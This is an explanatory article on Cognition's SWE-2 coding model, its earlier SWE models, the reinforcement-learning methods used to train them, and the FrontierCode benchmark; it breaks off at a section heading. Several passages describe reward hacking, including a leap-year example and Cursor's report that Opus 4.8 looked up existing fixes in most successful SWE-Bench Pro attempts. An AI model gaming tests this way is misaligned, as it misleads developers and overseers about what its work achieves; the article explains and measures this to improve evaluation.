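# SWE-2, Cognition's coding model built on Kimi K3

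## What SWE-2 is and the terms needed to follow its story

SWE-2 is a language model for programming, which the American company Cognition released on 10 September 2026. Cognition made it by further training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training sets). Kimi K3 has open weights, meaning that anyone may download those numbers and train them further under a licence. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that SWE-2 scored 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1 Main, the company's own test of whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code, against 50.9% for Anthropic's model Fable 5.1. It also reports that SWE-2 cost 64% less than Fable 5.1 on that test.

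Cognition's main product is Devin, a program that takes a software task described in ordinary words and tries to make the necessary code changes. *Cognition*, an investment researcher's profile of the company by Yuan and Chen, dates Devin's public launch to March 2024. The founders, Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan, had all won gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. Yuan and Chen date the founding to November 2023, while Cognition (2026) gives January 2024. Two days before SWE-2 came out, Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) gave a valuation of $48 billion and revenue running at almost $900 million a year. On 3 December, Cognition (2026) reported a valuation of $78 billion and revenue at a yearly rate of over $1.4 billion, and counted 14,000 engineers using Devin at the bank Citi alone.

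On the day of the release, programmers could use SWE-2 in Devin Desktop and Devin CLI. Devin Desktop is a code editor with a panel for managing agents, which Cognition sold as Windsurf until June 2026. Devin CLI runs in a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. Cognition also began rolling SWE-2 out to Devin Web, where Devin works on a rented machine in the cloud, and to Devin Fusion, which Cognition describes as combining leading models for planning and review with cheaper ones for the work in between.

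### A bug, a model and a harness

A small online shop might keep its code in a repository, the shared folder of files and past versions that its programmers work from. If the function that calculates delivery dates crashes on every order dated 29 February, a programmer can paste the error message into Devin and ask for a fix.

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program, so another piece of software, the harness, does this for it. The harness sends the model the error message and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request, such as a search of the repository for the name of the function that crashed. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back. The model might then request to read a file, run the shop's existing tests, replace two lines and run the tests again, one step at a time. The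 loop ends when the model writes a closing message without requesting another tool. A language model that works on a software project in this way, with nobody directing each step, is a coding agent. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long job the harness also has to shorten or drop old results to make room.

SWE-2 is a model, and Devin is the agent that runs it. Devin can also run other models. Cognition's *Models*, a page of Devin's documentation, lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alongside Cognition's own, as well as open models such as DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. Users can switch between models with a single command. The Devin Desktop editor can run Devin and agents from other makers, including OpenAI's Codex, according to Cognition's *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* (2026).

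Strictly speaking, a test score belongs to a model and harness together, because the same model can do better in one harness than in another. One harness may have a better search tool, or may drop a file that the model needs ten steps later. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) charts score against cost for SWE-2's successor and lists the harnesses (Devin CLI, Claude Code, Codex and others) separately from the models.

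A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from the error message to the closing message. Two rollouts of the same model on the same bug will usually differ, because the model chooses each piece of text partly at random. The model might find the leap-year mistake in four steps in one rollout, but rewrite the whole calendar module and break the invoices in another.

The programmer can also set how much work goes into a rollout by choosing one of SWE-2's three effort levels: medium, high or max. At medium, SWE-2 might correct the function, run the tests and stop. At max, it might also look for other places in the shop's code that count days and write a new test for leap years. Cognition observed that SWE-2 gets to work sooner at medium and plans and explores more at the higher levels. The model reads and writes more text at higher effort, and customers generally pay by the amount of text.

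### Learning from attempts

If the shop's programmer does not check whether the bug is gone, a verifier must. A verifier is a test, rubric or program used to determine whether a rollout succeeded. For the leap-year bug, it could be a test that places an order on 29 February and checks the delivery date. Tests are quick and give a clear answer, but they catch only what their author thought of. A rubric can cover more, such as whether the repair copies code that already exists elsewhere in the repository, though a person or a second language model has to apply it.

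Some verifiers judge code without running it. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes one that scores coding agents' attempts. In its experiments, being good at picking the best of several attempts did not guarantee that a verifier would work as a source of rewards in training. The verifier also had to separate good attempts from bad ones in general, and its scores had to match how often attempts were correct.

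Verifiers are most useful in training. A language model gets its general abilities from a first round of training, in which it learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. This teaches it a great deal about what code looks like, but much less about how to track down a fault over forty steps. All training after that first round is called post-training. One kind of post-training has the model imitate good examples. Another kind, reinforcement learning (RL), has the model make its own attempts and adjusts it towards those that receive more reward.

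The shop's bug can serve as a training task. In a common form of RL, the training system makes eight copies of the repository and starts a rollout in each. The verifier gives a reward of 1 to each rollout that succeeds and 0 to each that fails. If three succeed, the average reward is 0.375, so each success is 0.625 above the average and each failure is 0.375 below it. The system then changes the model's parameters very slightly to make the text of the successes more probable and the text of the failures less probable, in proportion to how far each reward is from the average. The procedure doesn't identify which of the forty steps affected the outcome. But over many thousands of tasks, a useful habit, such as running the tests before stopping, appears more often in successes than in failures, so the adjustments strengthen it. Steps that don't affect the outcome appear about equally in both,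 so their adjustments roughly cancel.

If all eight rollouts succeed, or all eight fail, every distance from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Training tasks therefore have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but not so hard that it always does. As the model improves, a task that was useful last week may become too easy.

The other weakness is reward hacking, where a model earns the reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier without doing the task. Suppose the test checks only 29 February 2024. A rollout that makes the function return the correct answer for that date alone will pass, but the shop will crash again in 2028. This rollout gets the same reward as a real fix, so training makes the trick more probable too. Training for longer with the same flawed tests may only make the model better at exploiting them.

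### Why start from another company's model

The first round of training is very expensive for a model of Kimi K3's size, because it takes a huge stock of chips and text and a team that knows how to keep such a run from failing. A company that starts from open weights skips this round and spends its money on the training closest to its product. RL also works better when the starting model is strong. A weak model would fail all eight attempts at most realistic programming tasks and learn nothing from them, while a strong one succeeds often enough for RL to have useful successes to reinforce.

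Cognition also had commercial reasons for having its own model. It calls itself an "agent lab", a company that builds the agent and picks the best model for each job, whoever makes it. In *More Devins in More Places* (May 2026), Cognition wrote that customers cared more than ever about what they got for their money, and that it had begun expanding its model training programme earlier that year. Anthropic and OpenAI supply models to Devin but also sell coding agents that compete with it. With its own model, Cognition can offer customers a cheap option whose price isn't set by a competitor.

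Building on another developer's model has drawbacks. The size of the starting model largely determines what the finished one costs to run, and the new model inherits whatever habits the first developer trained in. The approach also depends on some developer continuing to publish good weights, though it need not be the same one each time. For SWE-2 Flash, a much smaller model released in November, Cognition started from a model by the American company Thinking Machines, according to *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (Cognition, 2026).

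Cognition calls Kimi K3 the "base model" of SWE-2, meaning the model from which its training run started. Many researchers use the term for a model that has had only its first round of training, with no post-training. Kimi K3 had already been through extensive RL for coding as an agent. Cognition then added more RL and says it added nothing else. A comparison of SWE-2 with Fable 5.1 therefore measures the combined work of Moonshot and Cognition. Measuring Cognition's contribution requires comparing SWE-2 with Kimi K3.

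It was not obvious beforehand whether a second round of RL would help much. Cognition had some evidence from its previous model, SWE-1.7, which started from an earlier Kimi model that had also had a lot of RL. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, reported large further gains and argued that these count against a "post-training ceiling", a point beyond which more post-training yields little. The gains show that Moonshot had not exhausted what RL could do for that model. They are weaker evidence about ceilings in general, since a developer with different tasks and verifiers may find improvements that the first one never looked for.

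### Score against cost

Cognition reports its results as points on a chart, with cost on one axis and score on the other, because a model that does slightly better for ten times the money is not better for everyone. The usual measure of cost is cost per rollout, the average money spent on model use for one attempt at one task. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which presents a later version of the company's test, calculates it from each model's list prices for developers, less any public discounts.

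Take an invented model with three effort levels:

| Effort level | Cost per rollout | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | $1 | 30% |
| High | $3 | 42% |
| Max | $8 | 48% |

A line through the three points is the model's cost–performance frontier, or Pareto frontier, which shows the best score the model can get at each cost. The line flattens as cost rises. Going from medium to high adds 12 points for $2 more, while going from high to max adds 6 points for $5 more. Failed attempts also cost money, so a solved task costs more than a rollout. Each solved task costs about $3.30 at medium ($1 divided by 0.30) and nearly $17 at max.

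A second model that solves 48% of the tasks at $3 per rollout has a point above the first model's curve. A customer who was paying $8 for the same score saves $5 per attempt, and one who was already paying $3 solves 6 percentage points more of the tasks. On these two measures, nobody has a reason to use the first model at high or max. Medium is still useful to customers who want to spend only a dollar, because the second model has no setting at that price. Saying that the second model lies above the whole curve would be a much stronger claim, because it would have to score higher at every budget the first one covers.

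The same kind of curve can be drawn through many models at once, and some of them fall far below it. Princeton's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a public leaderboard that plots coding agents' accuracy against their cost, includes an entry with OpenAI's o3 that cost $585.71 and solved nothing. An entry with DeepSeek V3 solved 10% for $30.17. Both models date from early 2025 and are long out of date, but the gap shows that a higher cost doesn't always mean better results.

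The cost axis on charts of this type is often logarithmic, so a small shift to the left can mean a cost several times lower. On Cognition's chart for SWE-2.1, for example, the marks run from $0.10 to $1, $10 and $100. Cognition subtitled its SWE-2 announcement "Pushing the Pareto Frontier" and makes the stronger kind of claim there, that training moved Kimi K3's entire curve, at the low-cost end as well as the high-cost end.

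## Cognition's earlier models, from SWE-1 to SWE-1.7 (May 2025 to July 2026)

Cognition developed most of SWE-2's training method while working on SWE-1.7, which it released two months earlier. The series began at Windsurf, then an independent maker of a code editor, which released SWE-1 (SWE stands for software engineering) on 15 May 2025. Cognition bought Windsurf that July, in what the business newsletter Stratechery called a rescue, and kept the SWE name for its own models.

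*SWE-1* (2025), an announcement now published by Cognition, explains why Windsurf trained a model. It argues that programmers spend only part of their time writing code, while model makers had trained their models mainly to produce finished code that compiles and passes a test. Real work moves through unfinished states in the editor, the terminal and the browser. Windsurf's editor recorded that work, along with users' corrections to the model, and the company built its training around those records. It released three sizes: SWE-1 for paying users, SWE-1-lite for everyone, and SWE-1-mini, which was fast enough to suggest the next edit as the programmer typed.

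Windsurf compared SWE-1 with Anthropic's models on its own tasks and in a blind experiment that counted how many lines of each model's code users kept. It placed SWE-1 close to the leading models but "not the absolute frontier". It admitted that it had "overfit" SWE-1 to the way people used its editor, so the good results in that editor were no surprise. SWE-1.7 has the same problem.

Cognition released SWE-1.5 on 29 October 2025 and promoted it for its speed. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) says that a 20-second wait breaks a programmer's concentration. The company ran the model on chips from the American company Cerebras at up to 950 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. It said this was 13 times the speed of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, so a 2,000-token reply would take about two seconds instead of 27. The harness was now the slow part, and Cognition had to rewrite the code that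 runs commands and checks for errors. Willison (2025), in *Introducing SWE-1.5*, noted that the company seemed unwilling to give details of the model it had started from, and that programmers could use SWE-1.5 only inside the editor.

### More reinforcement learning, and its side effects

Cognition's researchers had already used RL on narrower problems. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of a talk by Cognition's research lead, describes a first project in which the team, with a few interns and 32 GPUs, trained a model called Kevin-32B to write fast GPU code. The model's reasoning filled with exclamations when a run was about to fail, and the team learnt to treat these as a warning. The next project, SWE-grep, found relevant files in a repository and could run eight searches at once. ZenML's summary garbles model names and gives the wrong base model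 for SWE-1.7, so its details are less reliable than those in Cognition's own posts.

Cognition trained SWE-1.6 with RL on whole programming tasks at a much larger scale. Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported on 1 March, in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, that they had started from the same pre-trained model as SWE-1.5 but could now use about a hundred times as much computing power. With the run still in progress, SWE-1.6 scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from real software projects. ZenML adds in its summary that over a single run, the share of internal tasks solved rose from 52% to 68% and average thinking length rose from roughly 4,000 tokens to 8,000.

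Baronio and colleagues found that some of the extra thinking was wasted, because the model reasoned in loops and checked its own work too often. It had also learnt to search with terminal commands instead of the harness's search tools, because commands can do more in one step. That helped it solve tasks faster, but a user who had to approve each command might get a request every 10 to 20 seconds. None of this lowered the benchmark score. Cognition released the finished SWE-1.6 on 7 April under the title "Improving Model UX" (user experience), according to its research page. By late May it was the most used model in Windsurf, according to Cognition's funding announcement.

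Cognition was also testing the case for small, specialised models. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling et al., 2026) describes a bug detector trained with RL and compares it with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses bugs or raises false alarms. On tasks like those in training, the detector started 0.09 behind Opus and caught up. On other kinds of task, training narrowed the gap from 0.49 to 0.29.

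### What SWE-1.7 scored

Cognition released SWE-1.7 on 8 July 2026, again on Cerebras chips, at 1,000 tokens a second. This time it named the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Pan and colleagues gave these results:

| Benchmark | SWE-1.7 | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.6 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.3% | 30.1% | 9.4% | 43.0% | 38.5% | 46.5% |
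| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 72.7% | 39.7% | 84.2% | 83.0% | 86.9% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 73.5% | 58.3% | 76.8% | 80.5% | 84.4% |

FrontierCode gives each solution a weighted score for the qualities a maintainer would look for, or zero if it fails an essential one. Developers outside Cognition made Terminal-Bench, which consists of tasks done in a terminal, and SWE-Bench Multilingual, which uses problems from public projects in several programming languages.

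SWE-1.7 scored almost 33 points higher than SWE-1.6 on FrontierCode. Most of that gain came from the change of base model, because Kimi K2.7 scored nearly 21 points more than SWE-1.6 before Cognition trained it. Cognition's training added the other 12.2 points. It also added 8.8 points on Terminal-Bench and 4.3 points on SWE-Bench Multilingual.

### Why long training runs stall

At each position, a language model calculates a number called a logit for every token it could write next. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is e^(xᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(x) over all the tokens, where x is a token's logit. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread. Two equally likely tokens have an entropy of 1 bit. If one of them has a probability of 99%, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

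RL usually lowers entropy because it makes the text of successful rollouts more probable. Entropy collapse happens when entropy falls so far that the model makes nearly the same attempt every time. Eight rollouts on one bug then tend to earn the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from. Pan and colleagues describe rewards levelling off within a few hundred steps, where each step is one update of the model's parameters.

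The danger is greater for a company that continues another developer's RL, because the model may already have little entropy left. In *Continued Training with Entropy Preserving RL*, Becker, Philips and Garg (2026) trained models in two phases. Performance stalled and then fell with GRPO, a standard method that compares each rollout with the average of its group, but kept improving across tasks with a method that actively preserved entropy.

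Pan and colleagues explain one surprising cause of collapse with an example of three tokens. The first is somewhat more likely than the second, and the third is very unlikely (say 60%, 39% and 1%). If the model happens to choose the third token and then fails the task, training will make that token less probable.

The gradient of log p₃ is the direction to move the three logits to make token 3 more probable. It is (−p₁, −p₂, p₁ + p₂), or (−0.60, −0.39, +0.99) with these numbers. The training system multiplies this gradient by the rollout's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward. A failed rollout has a negative advantage, which flips every sign, so the third logit goes down and the first two go up. The first goes up more than the second (0.60 against 0.39) because its token was already more probable.

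The ratio between the first two probabilities, p₁/p₂, equals e^(x₁−x₂), so it grows as the gap between their logits widens. If the advantage times the step size is −1, which is far larger in magnitude than in real training, the new probabilities are about 65.3%, 34.4% and 0.2%. The second token loses 4.6 percentage points and the third only 0.8, and entropy falls from 1.04 bits to 0.95. Yet the failure gave no information about whether the first token was better than the second.

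A successful rollout containing the third token would instead bring the first two closer together. Pan and colleagues argue that rare tokens appear more often in bad rollouts than in good ones, because a very improbable token is often a sign that the attempt has already gone wrong. The two effects therefore don't cancel, and the net result over thousands of rollouts is sharpening.

Their remedy is top-p sampling. The harness's text generator ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, and picks only from those. With a threshold of 95%, it keeps only the first two tokens in the example, which add up to 99%. The model can't choose the third, so training never penalizes it and the side effect on the other two doesn't occur.

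Top-p sampling also excludes any unlikely token that would have led to a better solution. Rewarding the most likely token sharpens the probabilities too, so not every cause of collapse is addressed by top-p sampling. Pan and colleagues say only that it contributes significantly. According to ZenML's summary, the changes together made the fall in entropy during the SWE-1.7 run almost imperceptible.

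### Learning from an older copy of the model

In RL training, some chips, the generators, run the model to produce rollouts, and others, the trainers, use the finished rollouts to update the model. In synchronous RL, the two groups take turns. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centres, a trainer that finishes its update early must wait for the generators to complete their batch. Coding tasks make the wait longer, because one rollout may take minutes and another hours.

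Asynchronous RL lets the generators and trainers both work all the time. The generators put finished rollouts in a queue, the trainers make an update whenever the queue holds enough, and the generators receive the new parameters while they work. For SWE-1.6, Baronio and colleagues worked out how to divide the chips so that neither group waits. The trainers must process the whole rollout, including the files and test results that the model read. If the model reads r tokens for every token it writes, the ratio of training chips to generating chips should be (1 + r) times the generating speed per chip, divided by the training speed per chip.

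Suppose the model reads one token for each one it writes, a generating chip writes 1,000 tokens a second, and a training chip processes 4,000. Training covers both the tokens read and the tokens written, so the company needs 2 × 1,000 / 4,000, or half, as many training chips as generating chips. With 900 chips, it should use 600 to generate and 300 to train. If each generating chip runs eight rollouts at once, 4,800 are always in progress. With 1,200 rollouts in each update, the trainers make about four updates between the start and the end of a typical rollout, a lag researchers call staleness.

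Staleness means that the model learns from attempts by an earlier version of itself. Even without any lag, the generators' and trainers' copies of the model produce slightly different probabilities because they do their arithmetic differently. For SWE-1.6, Cognition ran the generators in NVFP4, a format that stores each number in only four bits, which made them two to three times as fast as they were with more precise formats. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each token, and these small differences compound over a long rollout. If the two copies' probabilities differ by 1% in the same direction on each of 1,000 tokens, their probabilities for the whole text differ by a factor of about 21,000.

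Pan and colleagues list three corrections from their earlier, smaller runs. Importance sampling changes how much each token counts in the update. If the generator gave a token a probability of 20% and the trainer gives it 10%, the token counts half as much. Quantization-aware training simulates rounding during training so that the model's behaviour changes less when the generators round its numbers. Routing replay is for models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can send a token to different experts in the two copies, so the trainer reuses the generator's expert assignments.

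Because the system tolerates some lag, its trainers and generators can be far apart. According to ZenML's summary, the SWE-1.7 trainers were in the United States and the generators were in the United States, Canada, Malaysia and Australia, which is consistent with the three continents in Cognition's post. Cognition spread the work across sites because it could rent several smaller groups of chips sooner than one large one. The generators send only text and rewards to the trainers, but the trainers send back much more data because every update changes the parameters of a very large model. CoreWeave's *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (2026), the notice for a conference talk by Baronio, mentions compressed updates and frequent hardware failures. Cognition passed the updates through online file storage and designed the system to keep training when machines broke down.

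### Better tasks and longer jobs

Pan and colleagues ran automatic tests on each training task to check that it worked, then removed tasks the model would learn little from, such as those it always solved or always failed. They also "hardened" tasks against reward hacking.

Cursor, which makes a rival code editor and its own Composer models, has measured how much reward hacking can inflate a benchmark score. It examined Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-Bench Pro and found that in 63% of them the model had looked up the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Training tasks can expose their answers in the same way.

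Long jobs can exceed the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. Cognition trained SWE-1.7 in self-compaction, where the model summarizes its work so far and continues from the summary, instead of leaving the harness to drop old text. After 80 steps on a payment bug, for instance, a useful summary might record the two explanations the model has ruled out and the test that still fails.

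The summary is part of the rollout, so the reward applies to it too. If the model leaves out the failing test and then breaks the code, the rollout fails and training makes similar summaries less likely. Cursor had used the same method. Cassano and Rush explain in *Training Composer for longer horizons* that the method lets a model learn from rollouts much longer than its context window, including tasks that take hundreds of actions. Cognition added what it calls an alternating length penalty to shorten the model's output without making it less accurate.

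### Is there a post-training ceiling?

The gains over Kimi K2.7 show that Moonshot had left room for improvement, but Pan and colleagues need more evidence to argue against a post-training ceiling. Scores from before and after training can't show whether progress was still steady at the end or had nearly stopped. The SWE-1.6 preview is a reason for caution, because it used roughly a hundred times the computing power and scored 11% higher. RL can keep improving a model even as each further gain requires much more computing power.

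The largest gain in points was also on Cognition's own benchmark. In mekpro's Hacker News thread *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence*, one commenter noticed that Cognition's model did well on Cognition's test and Cursor's on Cursor's. The commenter suspected that each company drew its training data and its test from the same records of customers at work. For FrontierCode that is probably wrong in detail, since Cognition had open-source maintainers write the grading criteria. But Pan and colleagues say they applied one set of principles about good engineering to both the benchmark and the training. Part of the 12 points may therefore come from learning Cognition's particular standards. That benefits customers who share them, but it is weaker evidence of greater general ability.

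The other two benchmarks remove some of this doubt, because they show that the improvement was not confined to FrontierCode. Cognition's training closed 32% of the gap to a perfect score on Terminal-Bench, 17% on FrontierCode and 16% on SWE-Bench Multilingual. However, SWE-1.7 beat Opus 4.7 only on FrontierCode and lost to it on the other two.

SWE-1.7 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by much more on DeepSWE, a newer test, than on FrontierCode. In the results that Cognition published with SWE-2, SWE-1.7 scored 42.0% on FrontierCode against 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 37.7% on DeepSWE against 72.7%. DeepSWE consists of 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch so that no model could have seen the answers, according to AI Engineer's (2026) account of a conference talk. Cognition's training may have helped on DeepSWE too, but the company gave no DeepSWE score for Kimi K2.7 to compare with.

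Cognition's later models provide better evidence about the ceiling, and they show that if Kimi K3 has one, SWE-2 was not close to it. On the stronger Kimi K3, the RL that produced SWE-2 added 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks, about half of SWE-1.7's gain on FrontierCode. That alone might suggest that RL had little left to add, but in November SWE-2.1, which Cognition also trained from Kimi K3 using only RL, scored 41.3% on the harder FrontierCode 2.0, against 24.1% for SWE-2.

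### Too careful on simple tasks

Users complained that SWE-1.7 explored and thought too much on simple tasks, as Cognition acknowledges in its post on SWE-2. The model read a lot of a project's code before changing anything, and on FrontierCode it took a median of 48 steps to make its first real edit. Reading this much can prevent mistakes in a complicated, unfamiliar project, but it makes a one-line correction slower and more expensive.

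Cognition's choice of tasks may have encouraged the habit, because its filter for learning signal tends to remove the easiest ones. In the remaining tasks, reading one more file might determine whether the model succeeds, so it gets little practice at finishing easy tasks quickly. For SWE-2, Cognition kept most of the recipe but penalized the model for the cost of each attempt, with a different penalty at each effort level.

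## FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark for mergeable code (June and July 2026)

Cognition published FrontierCode, the benchmark behind SWE-2's headline score, on 8 June 2026, a month before SWE-1.7. It is meant to measure whether a project would accept a model's code. Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a pull request, a set of edits that a maintainer of the project reviews and either merges or rejects. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that older benchmarks check only whether code works, while maintainers also want it to be readable, come with useful tests and leave unrelated code alone. It cites experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote changes that maintainers would have rejected.

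One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings in many places. The model has to write a function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to the error stream, and then use it wherever the program prints a warning. Some warnings run over several lines, and the maintainer wanted each whole message to go through the new function. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and the rest straight to the error stream.

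Both versions print the same text, so a test of the output can't distinguish them. But if somebody later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer considered this a reason to reject the change, so Opus 4.8 received no credit for code that worked. FrontierCode measures agreement with the particular people who wrote its criteria, and another maintainer might reasonably have merged the change and tidied it up afterwards.

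The LOG_WARNING criterion is also a prediction about future upkeep. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, a 2026 paper on what happens to agents' code after it is merged, argues for measuring upkeep directly by tracking whether the code survives and how much work it creates for the project over time. FrontierCode can't do this because it grades each solution as soon as the model finishes.

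### The tasks and the people who wrote them

More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks, drawing on 36 repositories they maintain. Lu and colleagues say each task took over 40 hours, which comes to at least 6,000 hours for all 150. The developers went beyond the single pull requests that earlier benchmarks had scraped automatically, and picked out chains of related pull requests and informal requests for changes.

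The model receives a short description of the job and the project's general guidelines on testing, formatting and style. The descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, so the model has to infer from the code more of what the maintainer wants. Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. FrontierCode has far fewer tasks but covers three times as many languages. Its solutions are smaller than those in DeepSWE, but Lu and colleagues found that agents solved fewer of its tasks, which are difficult more because of the standard of work they require than the amount.

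Cognition divided the tasks into nested sets. Extended contains all 150, Main the hardest 100 and Diamond the hardest 50. At launch, Opus 4.8 led on all of them, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 was the best open model:

| Model | Extended (150) | Main (100) | Diamond (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 51.8% | 34.3% | 13.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37% | 16% | 3.8% |

Because the sets are nested, each model's score on the tasks that a smaller set leaves out can be calculated, assuming that the model did best at the same effort level on every set. On the 50 easiest tasks, which Main leaves out, Opus 4.8 scored about 87% and Kimi K2.6 about 79%. On the 50 tasks that are in Main but not in Diamond, Opus 4.8 scored about 55% and Kimi K2.6 about 28%. Main leaves out tasks that both models could mostly do, so the gap between them looks proportionally wider.

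### How a solution gets its score

Each task's author writes a list of weighted criteria and marks some as blockers, which are requirements a change must meet or a maintainer would refuse it. Correctness is a blocker, and speed or a limit on how much code the model changes can be one too. The other criteria cover qualities such as style and readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise it passes, and its score depends on the combined weight of the criteria it meets.

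Take the online shop whose delivery dates crash on 29 February, and suppose that its maintainer writes five criteria with weights that add up to 100:

| Criterion | Blocker? | Weight | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct delivery date for 29 February in any leap year | Yes | 40 | Met | Met |
| New test fails on the old code | Yes | 20 | Met | Met |
| No changes outside the calendar module and its tests | Yes | 10 | Met | Failed |
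| Uses the shop's existing leap-year function | No | 20 | Failed | Met |
| Follows the shop's naming style | No | 10 | Met | Met |

Solution A satisfies every blocker and earns 80 of the 100 points, so it passes with a score of 80%. Solution B meets criteria worth 90 points, but it fails with a score of 0% because the model also reformatted the invoice code, which the maintainer had ruled out.

This scoring penalizes near misses heavily. In ordinary work, the maintainer would ask the programmer to remove the invoice changes, which would take a minute. FrontierCode doesn't allow revisions, so solution B scores no higher than an empty reply. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a later benchmark that also uses expert-written tasks and rubrics, gives partial credit to distinguish solutions that make most of a change from those that make little of it. It too has rules against rewarding changes that a reviewer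 would reject.

An ordinary test can check the delivery date. To check the new test that the model wrote, the grader runs it on the old, broken code, where it has to fail. Lu and colleagues call this a reverse-classical criterion. A test that passes on the broken code could not have caught the bug, and agents do write such tests. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines coding agents' fixes for slow programs, including 30 that maintainers had merged. For most of the merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. Nine of the 30 fixes brought no significant gain in speed or made the program slower. Maintainers evidently merge some poor work, so a FrontierCode criterion that someone has spent days refining may be stricter than their usual review.

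To check the limit on changes outside the calendar module, the grader can compare the edited files and the number of edited lines with what the maintainer allows. A language model judges finer limits, such as whether an edit stays inside one function, and criteria like readability, which no ordinary test can measure.

Tests can also be too rigid. If the maintainer's test calls a function named delivery_date and the model has named its version get_delivery_date, a valid solution fails. To prevent this, Cognition built a tool called mutagent, which uses a language model to adjust the test or the code under test so that the names match before the test runs. This lets valid solutions pass when they differ from the expected one, although a bad adjustment could also hide a real fault.

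### Scores and pass rates

Cognition runs each model five times on every task at every effort level, averages the results, and reports the level at which the model did best. If the five attempts at the shop's bug score 80%, 80%, 100%, 0% and 0%, the pass rate is 60% and the score is 52%. The score can't be higher than the pass rate, because a passing solution scores at most 100%.

In a post on X on 30 June, Cognition (2026) reported both a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on Extended. Sonnet 5's passing solutions therefore earned about 93% of the available points on average (53.8 / 57.6). Blockers accounted for nearly all the points it lost, and the weights for style and readability made little difference to its result.

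The percentages that Cognition publishes for the next version, FrontierCode 1.1, are scores rather than pass rates. The SWE-2 announcement opens with an unlabeled "50.0%", but Cognition's later post on FrontierCode 2.0 lists the same figure as a score. *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page by the benchmark-tracking research group Epoch AI, also describes the Main figure as the rubric score and adds that Cognition reports a pass rate separately. So 50.0% doesn't mean that half of SWE-2's solutions were mergeable. The share that cleared every blocker is at least 50%, and probably a few points higher.

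Chance affects these scores too. Each Main score averages 500 attempts, each scored between 0 and 1, so its standard error (the typical size of the error due to luck) can be as large as 2.2 percentage points. Reporting only a model's best effort level also raises scores slightly, because the highest of several noisy results is often a lucky one. This raises the score of a model with five effort levels more than that of a model with two.

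### Quality control and the 81% figure

A grader can accept a bad solution (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). To find false positives, each FrontierCode task's author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to pass with wrong or unfinished work. Cognition also has Devin look for exploits. To find false negatives, the author writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. The author then writes four more solutions of different quality, aimed at scores from 0 to 100%, to test whether the criteria distinguish between them.

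An experienced contributor then reviews each task, followed by a Cognition researcher. Cognition's researchers also attempt a random selection of tasks to see whether the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. Most tasks go back for revision several times.

Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode's false positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. The reduction is relative, so if SWE-Bench Pro wrongly accepted 20 of every 100 solutions, FrontierCode would wrongly accept about four. Elsewhere in the same post, they apply the 81% to all misclassification errors, which include false negatives, and compare FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks" instead of SWE-Bench Pro alone. The same figure is unlikely to be correct for both claims.

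Cognition describes its method only as an analysis of agents' trajectories (records of what the agents did) and shows the results in a chart. Counting false positives requires somebody to decide, independently of the grader, which accepted solutions are bad. To check the count, an outsider would need to know who decided, by what standard and for how many solutions. A lower error rate than SWE-Bench Pro's is easy to believe because FrontierCode involves so much checking, but the 81% is Cognition's own estimate, and nobody else can reproduce it from what the company has published.

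### What changed in version 1.1

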